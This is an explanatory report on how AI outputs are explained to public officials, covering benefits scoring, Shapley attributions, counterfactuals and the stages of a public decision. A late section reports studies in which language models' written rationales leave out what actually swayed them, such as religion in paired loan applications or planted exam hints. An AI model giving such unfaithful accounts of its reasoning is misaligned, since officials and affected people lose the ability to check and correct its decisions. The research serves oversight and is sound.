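# What AI systems must explain at each stage of a government decision

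## What does it mean to explain an AI system to a public official?

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick cases for review, gather facts, suggest outcomes and draft letters. The officials who work with these systems remain answerable for the decisions. An official here is anyone who decides a case for a public body or prepares the decision, such as a caseworker in a benefits office, an adjudicator on a tribunal or a police officer. Explaining an AI system to an official means describing how the system reached one output or how it works in general. Such a description is a *model explanation*. It differs from the *reasons* for a public decision, which are the facts and legal rules that justify it. The agency must be able to state those reasons whether or not a computer had any part in the case.

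The US government's 2025 inventory of its own AI lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Officials may encounter such systems at any stage: adoption, case selection, fact-finding, determination (when the official decides the case), notice to the person affected, appeal and audit.

### What the systems do and what officials still do

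Government programs called AI can have very little in common. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort them into five types. They separate two types only where the technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether an applicant can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. For an official's daily work, three broader categories are enough: fixed rules, statistical scores and language-model assistants.

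In a rule-based system, programmers write fixed rules by hand, usually from a statute or a policy manual. For example, if a household's income is below a certain sum, the office pays the difference. The program learns nothing from data, and scholars disagree about whether it counts as AI. Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, used such a program to automate part of its social assistance, the benefit of last resort. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* describes the programs in Swedish welfare offices as "quite simple rule-based algorithms". In the survey it cites, 8% of municipalities automated some of their work and only Trelleborg used the software for decisions. OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, recorded that just over 70% of the town's applicants applied through its digital service.

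Officials in Sweden can also keep more of the work. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a software robot that carries out parts of the investigation and proposes a decision, which a social worker may then review. Rystrøm and colleagues report that in American state systems that determine benefit eligibility, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, caseworkers often review a sample of outputs before the agency finalises them. Under either arrangement, much of the discretion caseworkers once exercised in each case has moved to the code and the people who wrote it.

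A statistical score comes from a model that has found patterns in past cases. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses such a score to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Its Family Screening Tool is a logistic regression. It multiplies each recorded fact about a family by a weight learned from old child-welfare records, adds the products and converts the total into a probability, which it reports on a scale of 1 to 20. A call screener still decides whether the report warrants an investigation. Auditors can read the weights and see which facts raise scores. They could not do that with a large neural network or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, so an agency using one of those models has to rely on approximate, after-the-fact explanations.

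Language-model assistants produce text. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, gives its asylum decision-makers two of them. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country by searching the ministry's policy notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) stresses that decision-makers cannot rely on either tool alone to decide a claim. Specialists checked every interview summary before it reached the pilot's users, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

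According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group that draws on ministers' letters and freedom-of-information answers, the policy search tool reached all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026. In a parliamentary answer of 28 April 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces, the minister Alex Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Open Rights Group objects that nobody requires them to check the tools' output against the source. Both statements can be true. Reading the whole transcript gives officials a chance to catch a bad summary, but the duty to read it does not require them to compare the two, and having read the summary first may influence how they read the transcript. According to a legal opinion that EIN, an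 immigration-law information service, reported on in March 2026, both tools write new text for the decision-maker, whereas an index would only point to existing text.

A newer kind of system links such steps and acts on its own between them. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work this way, but Rystrøm and colleagues consider this kind of system to be still at an early stage.

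How much of a decision is left to the official depends on more than the technology. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, borrows a five-level scale from Simmler and Frischknecht. At the lowest level, the machine offers options and a person chooses. At the second, it acts once a person approves; at the third, it acts unless a person vetoes; at the fourth, it acts and then informs someone; and at the fifth, it acts without telling anyone. A fixed rule can operate at any of these levels. The Allegheny score belongs near the bottom. The asylum summariser is hard to place because it proposes no decision, yet it affects what the official knows when deciding. An agency that calls its tool "only decision support" therefore tells its staff little about what they need to check.

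### Why officials are an unusual audience

An engineer usually asks why a model produced an output in order to repair the model, but an official has to decide a legal question, and the output may bear on a different one. In child welfare, a score of 18 out of 20 is a forecast based on families with similar records. The official must still decide whether this child is in danger now and whether the law permits the county to step in. Rystrøm and colleagues note that predictive accuracy is not the goal in public administration, because decisions must also respect legal and moral commitments that may be missing from the historical data.

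The gap is wider when a decision involves discretion. Legislatures deliberately leave room for judgement with words like "reasonable" or "hardship", because they cannot foresee every case. AlgorithmWatch quotes a critic of the Swedish reforms who held that a professional social worker has to assess each application for aid individually. Defenders of automation can reply that a rule treats like cases alike, which is also a legal value. When a decision involves discretion, officials need to know what a system leaves out as much as what it takes in. For example, a list of the most important inputs will not include an applicant's illness if the form has no box for it.

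Officials also have limited time to read explanations, and agencies buy AI tools largely to save time. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals in Britain, nearly double the figure a year before, and judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision. In the asylum pilot, the designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the technology simple. But some users then told the Home Office that they had saved little time, because the summaries did not show them where in the transcript to look.

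Officials answer to several parties at once. The person affected wants to know why the decision was made and what to do next. A superior wants consistent decisions that follow policy, while a court looks for a lawful basis and a record. According to Caputo, outsiders must be able to tell what reasons, evidence and assumptions went into a decision, and which official or institution is responsible for it. An explanation of the model may help with the evidence and assumptions, but it doesn't establish who is responsible. Eastern Eye reports that Britain's immigration judges are allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot, a language-model assistant, to summarise evidence and list the disputed issues, but are told not to use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for the judgment. Rystrøm and colleagues warn of "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for situations in which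 the human nearest to an automated system is blamed for failures that he or she had little power to prevent. An official who signs a decision without the means to check the system's output is in this position.

### Four things that people call explanation

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using the word "explain" for four different things. A simple benefits case shows the differences. Rystrøm and colleagues invented a rule under which the software declines any applicant who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months. A woman applies, her record shows nine months of continuous unemployment, and the software recommends refusal.

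*Transparency* means that information about the system is available. The agency might publish the code, the policy behind it and a description of the data. Even then, the applicant and her caseworker may be unable to find the one line among thousands that affected her. The litigation over Trelleborg centred on this difference between available and usable information. Kaun (2020) recounts that a journalist went to the Court of Appeals for the source code under the Swedish principle of public access to official records. A trade union wanted meaningful information, which it specified as a decision tree and a screenshot of the interface, and it reported the municipality to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen. A programmer could reconstruct everything from the code, but the decision tree is closer to what a social worker could use.

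The *model explanation* in the applicant's case is that the software recommended refusal because her recorded unemployment was nine months and the limit is six. This is a case-level explanation, since it concerns one output. A system-level explanation would describe what the program is for, what data it runs on and how often it is wrong.

*Evidence that the output is correct* has to come from somewhere else. The sentence about nine months would read the same if a clerk had mistyped the date her last job ended, and someone would have to check a payslip or call the employer to find the mistake. For the system as a whole, evidence means tests, such as comparing the program's recommendations with decisions that experienced reviewers made independently on the same cases. The distinction is easy to lose with language models because their output is fluent prose that can sound like its own justification.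 New York City's MyCity chatbot told employers that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. If asked for its reasoning, it would have produced an equally fluent explanation, with no guarantee that the explanation reflected how the model had arrived at the advice.

The *reasons* are what the agency would put in its letter and defend on appeal. For example, it might write that a provision excludes people in a certain situation, that the documents show the applicant is in that situation, and that it therefore refuses the application. Countries' laws frame the duty to give reasons differently, but reasons refer to facts and legal rules, which normally don't include how the software works.

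An accurate explanation of a model can accompany an unlawful decision. Suppose the statute sets the limit at twelve months and a programmer typed six. The explanation that the program applied a six-month limit is accurate, but the refusal has no basis in law. Rystrøm and colleagues note that the failures of the American benefits platforms typically arose from rules that programmers had coded wrongly or from distortions of policy in the software, with no statistical learning involved. Their invented rule could lead to an unlawful refusal even if it were coded correctly. Suppose the limit in the policy really is six months and the applicant spent her nine months on maternity leave. Everyone can read the rule and the program followed it, but the rule disadvantages women who have had children most. Where the law forbids such indirect discrimination and the agency cannot justify it, the refusal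 is unlawful however well anybody explains the program.

Conversely, a caseworker can give complete reasons for a decision even when nobody can explain the model's output. Suppose an opaque model flags another applicant's file for an income check. The caseworker finds payslips above the statutory ceiling, confirms them with the applicant and refuses the claim, citing the ceiling. Those reasons don't depend on why the model flagged the file.

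In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt generalise from cases like this. They point out that the law has never required human officials to give a causal account of their decisions, such as which neurons fired or how much weight each consideration carried. The duty to give reasons exists so that people can challenge the legal basis of a decision, and they argue that a machine-assisted decision should meet the same standard as a human one, "no more, no less". They propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a caseworker and a program each draft a decision in the same case. A senior civil servant then finalises the more convincing draft without knowing who or what wrote each one.

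The argument is right about what reasons are, and it refutes the idea that an agency must open up a neural network before it can lawfully refuse a permit, but it has limits. A convincing draft can still be wrong about the facts, so the senior civil servant needs the file as well as the two drafts. The reasons in the income case were sound because the caseworker looked at the payslips. If she had accepted the flag and then searched for a ground to fit it, the letter might have read the same. Some faults also appear only across many cases. If the model flags one ethnic group far more often than another, every letter can be sound even though the selection is not. The Verfassungsblog essay itself limits the proposal to routine decisions in which written files and past practice matter most, and it acknowledges that adopting the present human standard may entrench the boilerplate that agencies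 already send out.

### The hope that each will correct the other

If model explanations are not reasons and do not show that an output is correct, their value to an official must come from what they help the official do. The usual hope is that people and machines make different mistakes. According to Van Rooy, human decision-makers are prone to cognitive biases, machines perform poorly when contexts change or information is incomplete, and a well-designed combination could outperform either alone, which is called *complementary performance*.

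Explanations are supposed to help an official follow the AI where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. This is different from trusting the AI more or following it more often. For example, a caseworker who learns that the software counted nine months of unemployment, and who knows the applicant had a baby, can see that the program treated parental leave as joblessness and can overrule it. A caseworker who likes an applicant and has skimmed the bank statements may change her mind when the explanation points to a second income on page four.

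Two habits stand in the way, automation bias and algorithm aversion. *Automation bias* is following an AI output although other available information shows it to be wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) calls this an error of commission and distinguishes it from an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Omissions are easy to miss because a caseworker who never opens an unflagged file makes no visible mistake. Officials often do complex tasks under time pressure, and both conditions may increase over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). But *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, and suggests that direct contact with the people affected might have the same effect. *Algorithm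 aversion* is the opposite failing, in which people disregard advice they should have taken.

*Selective adherence* means following an AI system's output mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. A caseworker might accept a high fraud score for an applicant from a minority he distrusts but dismiss the same score for an applicant who resembles himself. An agency worried about automation bias will look for officials who never overrule the system, so it will miss this caseworker, whose regular overrides look like independent judgement in its statistics. An explanation attached to the score may just give him better arguments for accepting it when he already wanted to believe it.

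## How are explanations of an AI output produced, and what do they leave out?

What an official can do with an explanation depends on how it was produced. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods into two families. The first uses models simple enough for people to read directly. The second is for more complex models and uses a separate procedure to produce an explanation after the model has given its output, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Language models fit neither family well, because the same model can write both the answer and the account of how it reached that answer.

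Suppose a benefits office uses a program to score claims and choose which ones to review. Every claim starts at 8 points. The program adds 12 if the claimant's income has changed since the last assessment, 9 if the records list two addresses for the claimant, and 6 if a document is missing from the file. It adds another 10 if the income has changed and a document is missing. Claims with 40 points or more go to review. One claimant has a changed income, two addresses and a missing document, so her claim scores 8 + 12 + 9 + 6 + 10 = 45.

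### Models that people can read directly

The benefit score is a *points score*, which an official could calculate by hand. A *rule list* is a short series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the result. For example, the office might review a claim if income changed and a document is missing; otherwise, review it if there are two addresses; otherwise, not review it. An *additive model* replaces the fixed points with curves. The time since the last review might add almost nothing in the first year and then more with every month, and the program adds up the values from all the curves. Allegheny County's child-welfare score is a similar kind of model.

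Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation leaves out nothing in the model. But a points table with 200 rows is hard to take in, and the reader also has to understand the inputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example from systems that predict which police officers risk a harmful incident with the public. A senior officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but can do little with a "positive first principal component of arrest data", which is a statistical blend of many records.

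A readable model can also leave out a lot. The points table doesn't show why a changed income is worth 12 points and a second address 9, whether those numbers came from past cases or were decided in a meeting, or whether the records are accurate. The entry "income changed" doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, which matters because a claimant whose income fell may be owed money.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

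If a model is too complex to read, a program can test it by changing the inputs and recording the resulting outputs. *Feature attribution* uses such tests to divide one output among the inputs that produced it. The benefit score doesn't need this method, but we can use it to show what the method does because we know its full table.

One simple way to measure each entry's effect is to remove it and see how far the score falls. The score drops by 22 without the income change, by 9 without the second address and by 16 without the missing document. These drops add up to 47, but the claimant has only 37 points more than someone with none of the three entries. The difference arises because the 10 points that the income change and the missing document add together are counted twice, once in each of their drops.

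The *Shapley value* avoids the double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint gain among players in a game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes it as a procedure in which inputs are added one at a time in random order, and each input's share is the average of what it adds. The three entries in the example can be added in six orders. The income change adds 12 points in the three orders where it comes before the missing document and 22 in the three where it comes after, so its share is 17. The missing document adds 6 or 16, also in three orders each, so its share is 11. The second address always adds 9. The shares add up to 37, as they should.

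In general, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the income change, the four groups are no inputs, the address alone, the document alone, and both. The income change adds 12, 12, 22 and 22 points to these groups, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted average is again 17 points.

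The formula is appealing because it guarantees that the shares add up to the difference that needs explaining, that two inputs with interchangeable roles get the same share, and that an input that makes no difference gets nothing. The Shapley value is the only division that meets these requirements along with a condition on how shares behave when two models are added together. However, calculating it exactly can take a lot of computing time. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) notes that an exact calculation has to cover $2^d$ groups of inputs for a model with $d$ inputs, which is more than a billion groups when there are 30 inputs. Programs such as KernelSHAP therefore estimate the shares from a sample of groups.

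Even an exact calculation leaves out the fact, shown in the points table, that two of the entries interact. An official who sees only 17, 9 and 11 might expect the score to fall by 11 if the claimant sends in the document, when it would fall by 16.

### Why two attributions of one case can disagree

To calculate $v(S)$, a program needs the output the model would give if an input were absent. Most models can't run with a blank, so the program fills it, usually with the value from a reference case, or *baseline*. The shares of 17, 9 and 11 came from comparing the claimant with someone who has none of the three entries. The office could equally compare her with someone whose income also changed but who has one address and a complete file. That person scores 20, which leaves 25 points to explain. Because the claimant and this baseline don't differ on income, income gets a share of zero and the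 missing document becomes the main factor.

| What the program calculates | Income changed | Two addresses | Missing document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares against a claimant with none of the three entries | 17 | 9 | 11 | 37 |
| Shapley shares against a claimant whose income also changed | 0 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Fall in the score when one entry is removed | 22 | 9 | 16 | 47 |
| Shapley shares of the yes/no review flag | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

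All four rows are correct. They differ because "why 45 rather than 8?" and "why 45 rather than 20?" are different questions. *The Explanation Game* (2019) found that Shapley methods gave significantly different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly, because each compared the case with different references. Using an average person as the reference can have odd effects. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), someone of average height and weight gets a share of zero for both, however much the model relies on them.

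The last row of the table divides credit for the decision to review, regardless of the size of the score. No single entry or pair of entries reaches 40 points, since even income and the missing document together give only 36. The claim goes to review only because all three entries are present, so each gets a third of the credit. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports disagreements of this kind between attributions of a model's probability and attributions of the yes/no decision drawn from it. A chart that explains the score could mislead an official who wants to know why a claim crossed the threshold. One remedy, which *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) explores for small neural networks, is to choose a baseline whose output equals the decision threshold.

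Methods also differ in how they treat facts that tend to occur together. Suppose the records note whether a claimant has moved house in the past year. The score does not use this, but everyone who moved has two addresses on file and nobody else does. A baseline method gives the move a share of zero. A *conditional* method fills in the absent inputs with what is typical for people who share the known ones. When the known inputs include the move, it fills in two addresses, so it splits the credit equally between the two facts. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a simple model of how diabetes progresses. The model used three of its ten inputs, yet the conditional method gave non-zero shares to the other seven.

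They consider such results counterintuitive and warn that someone checking for fairness might conclude that a model uses a forbidden characteristic when it does not. Defenders of the conditional method say that it is true to the data, whereas the baseline method is true to the model. Which method an agency needs depends on what the explanation is for. A claimant who asks whether the office held her move against her needs an account of the model, while an auditor who suspects that postcodes are acting as a proxy for ethnicity may learn more from an account of the data.

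People often choose an explanation method without much thought. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the accompanying online study, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran computational tests of eight versions of the Shapley value on the same models and found that none came out best on every measure. An attribution chart therefore needs, at least, a label that names the method and the comparison case, so that an official can tell what the numbers mean.

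### Finding what would have changed the output

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. A program finds one by trying altered versions of the case, usually starting with small changes, until the output changes. In the example, one such change is supplying the missing document, which would remove the 6 points for its absence and the 10 points for the combination. The claimant's score would fall to 29, and her claim would stay out of review.

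In the first comparison, the income change had the largest Shapley share, but the claimant cannot undo it. The missing document had a smaller share, and she may be able to fix that problem with a phone call. Ranking the factors by Shapley share therefore misleads a claimant who wants to know what to do next.

There can also be more than one counterfactual. With one address the claimant would score 36, and with no change in income she would score 23, so removing any one of the three entries keeps her out of review. A program that looks for the smallest change in points would pick the address. That helps if the second address is an old one the office forgot to delete, but not if she really lives in two homes. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore ask for changes the person can make, such as reducing a debt, rather than ones like becoming ten years younger. They also note that affected people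 can use an explanation to find mistakes in the data, and for that purpose a fact that nobody can change may be the most useful one to show.

Sometimes no helpful counterfactual exists. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined people whom a credit model had turned down and found that 41.0% could have reversed the result by changing one input, 36.8% would have had to change two or more at once, and 22.2% could do nothing to change it. A list of important inputs looks much the same for all three groups, so people in the last group may spend months improving things that cannot help them.

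Neither kind of explanation shows that an overpayment occurred. Suppose the claimant's income rose in March, she told the office the same week, and the office adjusted her payments correctly. She would still score 45, the shares would still be 17, 9 and 11, and sending the missing document would still lower her score to 29. To establish an overpayment, an official has to compare what the office paid her with what she was entitled to, using her payslips and the benefit rules. A claimant who was overpaid could also avoid review by sending in the missing document, and the overpayment would go unnoticed.

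The explanations give a number of points, which isn't a legal ground for recovering money either. For that, the office needs a provision that allows recovery and facts that meet the provision's conditions.

### Similar cases and confidence scores

An office can also give the official a set of earlier claims that resemble the present one. The program represents each claim as a list of values, measures the distance between the lists and retrieves the nearest claims. Suppose the screen shows five earlier claims with the same three entries, and reviewers found overpayments in four. These results are evidence of how such claims turn out, which the Shapley shares and the counterfactual don't provide.

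It is weak evidence, though. The office knows the outcome only for claims somebody reviewed, and the reviewers may have made mistakes or applied an older version of the rules. Which claims count as similar also depends on what the program measures. If it compares only the three entries, a student who has just moved and a landlord with two houses look identical. The retrieved claims may also have had no influence on the output, since the points table would give the claimant 45 even if the office had no earlier cases.

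A *confidence score* estimates how likely an output is to be right. It is *calibrated* if outputs are right as often as the score indicates, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs with a confidence of 80% are correct. The benefit score is not a confidence score, and 45 points does not mean a 45% chance of overpayment. To find that chance, the office would have to follow up many claims with the same score.

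A prediction can be useful even when it is probably wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a city looking for lead hazards that are present in 5% of homes. A model whose picks are right 30% of the time does six times better than random inspection, but it is still wrong about seven in ten homes on its list. An inspector who knows this figure will not treat a home's place on the list as proof of a hazard. But she cannot tell from it which of the listed homes are safe, or why the model picked any one of them.

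### A language model's account of its own answer

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary prose. Many current models generate written reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Others add a rationale afterwards. Either text is more output from the same model, so it has to be tested separately.

Explanations of an AI output should be tested for *faithfulness*, the degree to which they report what actually produced the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which calls an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". According to the same paper, an explanation can fall short by including steps that played no part or by leaving out something that mattered.

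An AI model generates its answer from all the text available to it, including the question, the case file and its own written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If a detail in the file affects the answer by the second route, the reasoning can be sensible throughout and still omit that detail.

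Researchers test for this by interfering with the text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the common methods: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting an error into the reasoning, or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same each time, the model probably did not depend on what it had written. Researchers also change one fact in the question and check whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a measure. For each fact, the researchers estimate how much the model's answers shift when only that fact changes, and how often its explanations imply that the fact mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. In the opening example, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, compared a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials.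 When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never sex.

The closest evidence to an agency's work comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which had seven language models choose job candidates to interview, approve loans and admit students. For each task, another model read 30 of the applications and suggested features that might affect the decision, such as religion or the formality of the writing. The researchers then produced two versions of each application, with and without the feature, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They reported a hidden influence if flips in one direction significantly outnumbered those in the other and the model had cited the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of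 the flipped cases.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debts as too high for his income, and approved the other, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion in either rationale. An official who read only one of them would have seen an ordinary financial argument and no sign that anything was missing.

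A single flipped pair might be chance, so the evidence comes from totals across many pairs. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Most of the other hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found were between 2 and 6 points. They favoured women and minority applicants throughout, though the researchers caution that other differences between the paired texts may have affected the direction. All seven models date from 2025, and the loan and admissions files were synthetic. The method also relies on a language model to judge what each rationale cites, and that model agreed with human readers 84% of the time. In a test, the procedure found 85% of the biases that the researchers had secretly planted in a model. The study gives good reason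 to think that such omissions occur, but an agency can't use it to work out how often its own system makes them.

Experiments with planted hints point to the same conclusion. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also depended on how it was measured, with an overall figure of 69.7% using one automatic judge and 82.6% using another.

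Software that shows an official only the model's final answer may also hide the more informative text, which is the reasoning. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% and only in the answer in 0.5%. These figures are rough, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and counts passing mentions.

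Written reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, although models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model that has to add up a year of irregular wages may well depend on the sums it writes down. There is less reason to expect this when it judges whether a claimant's excuse for a late form is reasonable, because it could reach a yes or no without the written steps. As Arcuschin and colleagues point out, even reasoning that the model needs can leave out part of what influenced it.

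Asking a model for one of the other kinds of explanation doesn't avoid the problem. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked models' own counterfactuals and lists of important words against the models' behaviour. They found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and concluded that self-explanations "should not be trusted in general". If a model writes that it would have decided differently had the claimant sent in the document, someone has to add the document and run the case again to check. The risk is greater if an office asks a language model to explain a score that another program calculated. The language model took no part in the calculation, so its explanation is only a guess unless it has the points table.

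### Why a citation is different

Language-model assistants often cite a section of a statute, a policy note or a page in the case file in their answers. The citation may be no more faithful than the rationale, because the model might have produced its answer from patterns in its training data and then found a passage to match. But an official can check a citation without knowing how the model works.

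Suppose an assistant writes that a claimant must report a second address within 14 days, and cites a regulation. The official can look up the regulation and check that it exists, was in force at the time and says 14 days. She can also read the next paragraph, which may contain an exception for people in hospital. If the regulation supports the statement, she can rely on the regulation, and how the assistant produced the statement no longer matters. Officials could not check the Home Office's interview summaries this quickly, because the summaries had no references to the transcript.

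Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, apply the same principle to whole explanations. They used a language model to help turn the rules of CalFresh, California's food benefit, into logical conditions. A separate program then tests whether the explanation in a benefit notice is consistent with those conditions and the facts of the case. If it is not, the program identifies the provision involved. The test works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the notice. A failed test means the explanation does not legally justify the decision, but the decision may still be right. The test depends on a correct translation of the rules, so someone has to check the translation against the statute.

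An official who checks only the assistant's citations will miss any relevant material it left out, such as a later amendment or a letter from the claimant's doctor. The answer may then be wrong even if every citation is accurate. To find such omissions, the official has to search the rules and the file herself.

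## Who needs which explanation at each stage of a public decision?

How useful an explanation is depends on who needs it and what they have to do next, so it helps to divide a public decision into stages. For example, a list of similar past claims can help a caseworker decide what to look for in a file, but it is little help to the claimant who receives the decision and may be no use to an appeal tribunal.

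At *adoption*, the agency decides whether to use an AI system and for what. *Case selection* determines which cases get attention. In *fact-finding*, officials establish what happened and find the rules that apply. An official decides the case at *determination*, and the agency tells the person affected in a *notice*. On *appeal*, a more senior official or a tribunal reviews the decision. An *audit* examines how the system has worked over many cases. These seven stages combine several published schemes with the usual legal order of a decision, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

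### One claim through seven stages

Take the benefits office that reviews claims scoring 40 points or more. The claimant with 45 points had a pay rise in March and emailed the office about it the same week. Suppose this time a clerk didn't record the change until May, so the office paid her too much for April. Suppose also that the office may recover an overpayment only if the claimant reported the change late.

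Long before this, a manager had to approve the scoring program. She needed to know what the program was for, which records it used, how often the claims it picked contained a real overpayment, and whether that rate was higher than with the office's existing way of choosing claims. She could approve it without knowing every entry in the points table.

The claim then appears on a caseworker's list, and he has a minute or two to decide what to look for. The three entries behind the score show him that he should check the income, the addresses and the missing document. He can judge how seriously to take this flag by the share of earlier flags that uncovered an overpayment.

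He collects the payslips and asks a language-model assistant to summarise the correspondence and find the rule on recovery. The summary leaves out the March email. A list of the documents the assistant had read might reveal the omission, but a link from each statement to its source would not.

A second official decides the claim. She has to determine whether the office overpaid the claimant and whether the rule allows it to recover the money, and she can't tell either from the score. She relies on the summary, concludes that the claimant reported a pay rise late, and orders recovery.

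The letter to the claimant should state the amount, the month, the provision and how to appeal. It should also state that the office thinks she reported the change late, so that she can spot the mistake, which a chart of Shapley shares would not let her do.

She appeals and attaches the March email. The tribunal can correct the decision from the email alone. If it also has the summary the official read, it can see how the mistake arose and check whether the summary left out anything else.

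An auditor who later reviews thousands of claims may find patterns that no single file shows. For example, clerks may often record changes late, or the entry "income changed" may mostly flag people who reported their pay rises promptly.

The table lists what people need at each stage for claims of this kind. The times are rough estimates for routine work, not measurements.

| Stage | Who needs the explanation | Question | Content that answers it | Time available | Harm if it is missing |
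|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Manager who approves the system | Is it good enough for this task, and whom could it harm? | Purpose, data sources, error rates overall and by group, comparison with current practice | Weeks or months | A flawed system affects every claim |
| Case selection | Caseworker with a list of flagged claims | Why this claim, and how often are such flags right? | Entries behind the score, results of earlier flags | A minute or two | The caseworker looks for the wrong thing or takes the flag as proof |
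| Fact-finding | Caseworker who assembles the file | What happened, which rules apply, and what is missing? | Links to documents and provisions, list of what the tool read | Minutes to hours | A false or incomplete account enters the file |
| Determination | Official who decides | Do the facts meet the legal conditions? | Evidence, provision, and the rule and figures behind any proposed outcome | Minutes, or longer if the facts are in dispute | The decision has no basis in fact or law |
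| Notice | Claimant | What did the office decide, why, and what can I do? | Reasons, facts relied on, the part automation played, how to appeal | Until the appeal deadline | The claimant cannot correct a mistake |
| Appeal | Senior official or tribunal | Was the decision right? | Original documents, the outputs the official saw, what the official did with them | Days or weeks | The appeal repeats the error |
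| Audit | Internal or external auditor | Does the system go wrong for many people, or for one group? | Logs, overrides, results for claims with and without flags | Weeks or months | A pattern of errors continues |

### The schemes behind the map

Amarasinghe and colleagues draw on more than a hundred projects to identify five purposes for explanations and who uses them for each. Developers use explanations to find errors in a model. Policymakers and regulators use them to judge whether to trust and adopt it. Staff who act on the output use them to decide whether to intervene in a case, and then to choose an intervention. People affected by a decision use them to dispute it or to get a better result next time.

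Their example of an error comes from systems that predict which police officers are at risk of a harmful incident. A department may take a long time to rule that an incident was unjustified, so a model trained on the complete record learns from rulings that would not yet exist when it has to make a prediction. An explanation can reveal this mistake by showing that the field "case state" has a suspiciously large influence on the predictions. The seven stages leave developers out because the first stage begins when an agency considers a system, but a manager can ask at adoption whether anyone has looked for errors of this kind.

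The taxonomy ties each explanation to someone's task, so an agency can test whether the explanation helps with that task. The taxonomy also separates the decision to intervene from the choice of intervention. A school may know which students are at risk of not graduating, but a student who is bullied needs different help from one who has no transport.

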